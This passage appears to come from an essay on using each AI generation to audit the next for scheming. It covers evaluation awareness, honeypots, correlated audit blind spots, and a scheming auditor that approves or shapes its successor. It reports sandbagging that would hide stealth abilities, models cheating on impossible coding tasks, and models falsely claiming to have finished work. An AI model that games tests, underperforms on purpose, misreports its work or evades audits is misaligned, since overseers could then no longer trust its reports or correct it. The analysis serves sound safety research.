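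Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Because the tests overlapped, they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. It was also unclear what tools and memory the model would have when people used it. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging either, which is especially a problem here because a model with excellent stealth could hide that ability by failing the stealth tests. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons-related risks.

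The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. A single change caused the damage when it reached a powerful system after ordinary controls had failed. The staff should therefore ask what N's work can trigger before a person looks at it. For example, if a favourable report from N automatically releases N+1, one careless sentence in that report could do great harm.

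An assurance based on what a model cannot do also becomes outdated as models improve. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied partly on the claim that its models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, though Anthropic was not highly confident that its tests had drawn out everything the models could do. By February 2026, Apollo Research was reporting near-perfect scores for an OpenAI model on tests of the ability to sabotage research. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to improve many of the underlying abilities because they make a product more useful. They recommend stating in advance what observation would invalidate an argument of this kind.

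In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a threshold that serves much the same purpose. A model reaches it when it is stealthy and aware enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then reassesses the risk periodically, including from its own employees' use of the model. It may still accept the model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous inclinations, but the case for relying on the model then depends on what it is inclined to do rather than on what it is unable to do.

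### Whether it would

The staff can audit N's disposition with the methods they would use on N+1, but they should look for misconduct in the kind of work N will do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two complementary ways to test whether a coding agent would undermine the safeguards that oversee it. One uses an automated auditor, a descendant of Petri, in simulated workplaces. The other builds "honeypots", tempting opportunities to misbehave, from the code of real internal alignment research. The staff could make a honeypot for N by leaving an obvious chance to weaken a test of N+1 in the code N is about to edit.

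N may recognise these tests too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since models don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes research suggesting that models may behave more safely in tests because of what they learn about evaluations during training, even when they never mention being tested.

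Training against scheming can make this worse. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI's anti-scheming training reduced covert behavior but also increased models' situational awareness, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the tests. If N has had such training, the staff should give less weight to a low rate of misconduct in scenarios that look artificial.

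One practical precaution is to check how easily models can tell that each test is a test. Li and colleagues found that on some benchmarks, three leading models rated transcripts, on average, more than 83% likely to have come from a test. Good behavior on such a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Bad behavior on an obvious test isn't conclusive either, because Gemini models have sometimes misbehaved after deciding that a scenario was a puzzle requiring unconventional solutions. N's written reasoning may help settle such cases, though the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models are doing.

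### Whether a good proposal is easier to recognise than to write

If the staff can't be certain of N's disposition, they need to be able to check its work. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky called the difficulty of doing this the core of his pessimism about using AI for alignment research. When an AI that may be lying presents a plan for aligning a superintelligence, people have to decide whether the plan is good. Yudkowsky doubted that they could reliably give it even a thumbs up or down, since an AI trained on their votes would learn what persuades them. He thought he could be fooled too, because he had watched other people fall for arguments that didn't fool him and concluded that some other argument would.

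Patel suggested publishing the AI's plan and inviting everyone to find flaws in it. Yudkowsky said the field already works this way: he and Christiano disagree, and people argue without finding out who is right. Patel thought this was because the field is young, and expected AI systems to produce more concrete proposals, which would be easier to judge. Yudkowsky answered that anything safe enough to test will not behave like the system that can kill people. He compared this to an investment adviser who demonstrates a strategy on a toy model and then asks for all of a client's money. The client may be able to check the toy model but must take the adviser's word that the real market resembles it.

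Patel argued that in most fields it is easier to verify a solution than to produce one, and Leike's plan assumes this too. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this is because people in those fields can test the solution or understand what makes an answer good. Testing a plan for superintelligence could be fatal, and people haven't agreed on what a good plan must contain.

The argument is strong against accepting a complete plan for superintelligence from an untrusted AI. It is weaker against the smaller jobs that N might do, and Yudkowsky himself made an exception for interpretability, which he considered easier to verify before anything goes fatally wrong. Carlsmith's answer is to start with such jobs. He sorts research by how people can judge it:

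- Some work either raises a number or doesn't, such as training a model to flatter its users less.
- Some resembles ordinary science, in which people can test an explanation with another experiment or check a proof.
- Some leaves people with nothing to do but think and argue, such as a forecast of how a much smarter system would behave.

Experiments could then improve the methods for judging work that people can only argue about. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't evaluate string theory directly, reach those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether readers who miss them on their own find them with help.

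How strict a check has to be depends on who did the work. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented a story so detailed and consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove nothing, because a superintelligence could easily have invented it. Similarly, a code review that catches an honest employee's mistakes may miss a bug that a saboteur has carefully hidden. If the audit of N's disposition is weak, the staff should give N only work that they could check even if N were trying to cheat them.

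This gives N plenty to do, but it doesn't entirely answer Yudkowsky. Someone still has to decide whether N+1's behavior can be predicted from experiments on existing models, which is the step he attacked with his investment adviser example. Carlsmith accepts that this question is at least partly conceptual, and so belongs to the kind of research that people are worst at judging. The staff need an answer before they release N+1.

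### False reassurance from an honest helper

That answer is the overall safety assessment, the estimate of how likely N+1 is to be scheming. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined such assessments in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026). They set aside the possibility of sabotage and argue that an honest helper could still produce a convincing assessment that is disastrously wrong.

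A piece of research may contain an error that everyone misses. The staff can't give N+1 a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or models with planted goals. N then has to judge how much the results reveal about N+1. N learned partly from human judgement, which is unreliable on such questions.

Training on reviewers' approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose N makes 100 mistakes in a batch of reports, and reviewers catch 90. Training teaches N to avoid the kinds they caught. The next batch has 10 mistakes, and the reviewers catch none. N has improved, but the staff may conclude that the reports contain no mistakes.

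N can also write reports faster than people can read them carefully, and its arguments may come to depend on concepts that reviewers can't follow. People already need to check current models' work for errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can detect most of these failures fairly easily for now, but the paper predicts that this will change as the work becomes harder to verify.

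Most sciences survive errors like these because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, but the delay did little harm. With N+1, people might discover the mistake by releasing a system that then escapes human control.

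All of this holds even if alignment research does not need a dangerous helper. Suppose N can do its job without reasoning like a schemer, has poor stealth and sincerely wants to help. N+1 may still be scheming, and N may still misjudge the evidence. A laboratory that kept N ignorant of deception to make it safer could increase the risk of misjudgment, because N would be less likely to notice that a schemer could have produced the same reassuring results.

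### When a second audit adds nothing

The assessment can also be wrong if the staff combine sound research badly. Suppose that, before any testing, the probability that N+1 is scheming is 10%, and that an audit catches 70% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models like N+1.

| Stage | Schemers left | Honest models left | Chance that a remaining model is scheming |
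|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed one audit | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Also passed an independent second audit | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| Also passed a second audit that misses the same schemers | 30 | 812 | 3.6% |

The independent second audit removes about two-thirds of the remaining risk. The audit with the same blind spot removes none, and the chance that a model that passes is scheming rises slightly, because that audit wrongly flags some honest models and catches no more schemers. In both cases, the staff see the same result: a model that has passed two audits.

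More evidence can make the mistake larger. In an example from *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, N writes ten papers that each suggest N+1 is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI characters work. If the papers were independent and each was as informative as one of the audits above, ten favourable papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about one in a million. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, all ten papers would be favourable even if N+1 were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1.8%, and more papers based on the same theory could not lower it.

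Some shared assumptions are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability tool, but others are hard to see. Copies of N tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same training, and human reviewers share biases too. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. A new ability in N+1 could also make many papers wrong at once, for instance if they all assume that a model can't interfere with its own training.

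The staff can partly measure how much the two audits' blind spots overlap by running both on the same set of models with planted goals. If each audit misses 30% of the schemers, independent audits would both miss the same model about 9% of the time, while audits with identical blind spots would both miss it 30% of the time. The overlap could be different for a goal that arose by accident, but the staff could still use the result to decide whether a second audit is worth running. A second audit that works differently would probably be the better choice, such as a search of N+1's internals after an audit based on conversation.

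Other remedies have drawbacks. The staff could base the assessment on a few important papers, which would leave fewer connections to track, but if N chooses the papers, the staff have to trust its choice. They could draw up a network of probabilities that shows which findings depend on which assumptions, but it can include only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. Debate between AI systems, in its present form, doesn't solve the problem, because it breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument and has no good way to recombine uncertain findings that may all be wrong together.

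The percentages in these examples are much tidier than a laboratory's would be. When Barrett and colleagues weighed the evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used the same reasoning as in the table, asking whether each result was more likely if the safety claim was true than if it was false. They reported their conclusions in words because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence were not independent. A laboratory that announces a 1.1% chance of scheming should therefore be able to explain why it treated its audits as independent.

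### From one generation to the next

The last step is to decide how large a gap to allow between generation N and generation N+1. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine starts with a model that is not scheming and uses each generation to help align and assess the next. Its advocates hope that if each gap is small, N will be able to do the research needed to align N+1. But very small gaps require more handovers, and each handover could fail.

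A general benchmark is a poor measure of the gap, since skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception need not rise together. A better test would be to plant deceptions in a model about as strong as N+1 is likely to be and see how many N finds. Part of the difficulty will be getting the target model to mistake the tests for real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that in families of open models, larger models are better at recognising evaluations. If N does badly, the laboratory can train a smaller successor first, or restrict N to work that people can check.

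Before training N+1, the staff should decide how large a gap they will accept, and they should measure the gap again whenever N+1's abilities jump. Google DeepMind uses a similar safety buffer. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level. It also tests again when it detects a significant jump. A fixed schedule might not be enough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro suddenly mastered three awareness challenges.

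Mistakes at one handover can affect all the later ones. Suppose the staff audit N themselves, as described above, and N passes. N then audits N+1, N+1 audits N+2, and so on. Each new model has a 10% chance of scheming before its audit, unless its predecessor interferes. An honest auditor is as accurate as the staff were, but a scheming auditor approves its successor whatever it finds. The table gives the chance that each model is scheming if every model so far has passed.

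| Model | If a scheming auditor can only approve its successor | If it can also give its successor the same hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| N | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| N+1 | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| N+2 | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| N+3 | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| N+4 | 3.7% | 19.7% |

Considering only the latest audit would give a figure of 3.4% every time. That would be nearly right if a schemer could only approve its successor, but badly wrong if it could also influence the successor's goals. Influencing them may be hard, because a scheming N would have to solve the alignment problem for itself before it could reliably give N+1 a goal. Even so, the difference between the two cases is a good reason not to let the model that audits N+1 also design N+1's training.

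The original mistake could be unintentional. Suppose that N invents a score for honesty that accidentally rewards confident answers. Researchers train N+1 to score well, and N+1 uses the same score to judge N+2. Each high score looks like new evidence of honesty, though all of them come from the same error. If N+1 is a schemer that the score failed to expose, a dishonest model will be judging N+2 with a faulty score.

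As AI systems take over more of the research, the laboratory's staff may also lose much of the practice they need to notice that something is wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model could weaken a company's safety measures, through sabotage or because employees come to rely on AI too much, leaving openings for a later model to exploit. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people at first set the research directions and write the assessment themselves. Later, the AI systems propose directions and increasingly write the assessments, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews a grant.

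The staff can keep an early mistake from spreading unnoticed by setting aside some tests that no AI helper designed and by running each new audit on the old models as well as the latest one. If an audit developed for N+3 finds a hidden goal in N, they have to reconsider everything N approved. They should also decide separately whether each new model is safe to deploy and whether to rely on it to audit the next one. N+1 may be safe enough to answer customers' questions, but before it audits N+2, the staff also need to estimate the chance that they can judge N+1's research well enough to know whether N+2 is safe.
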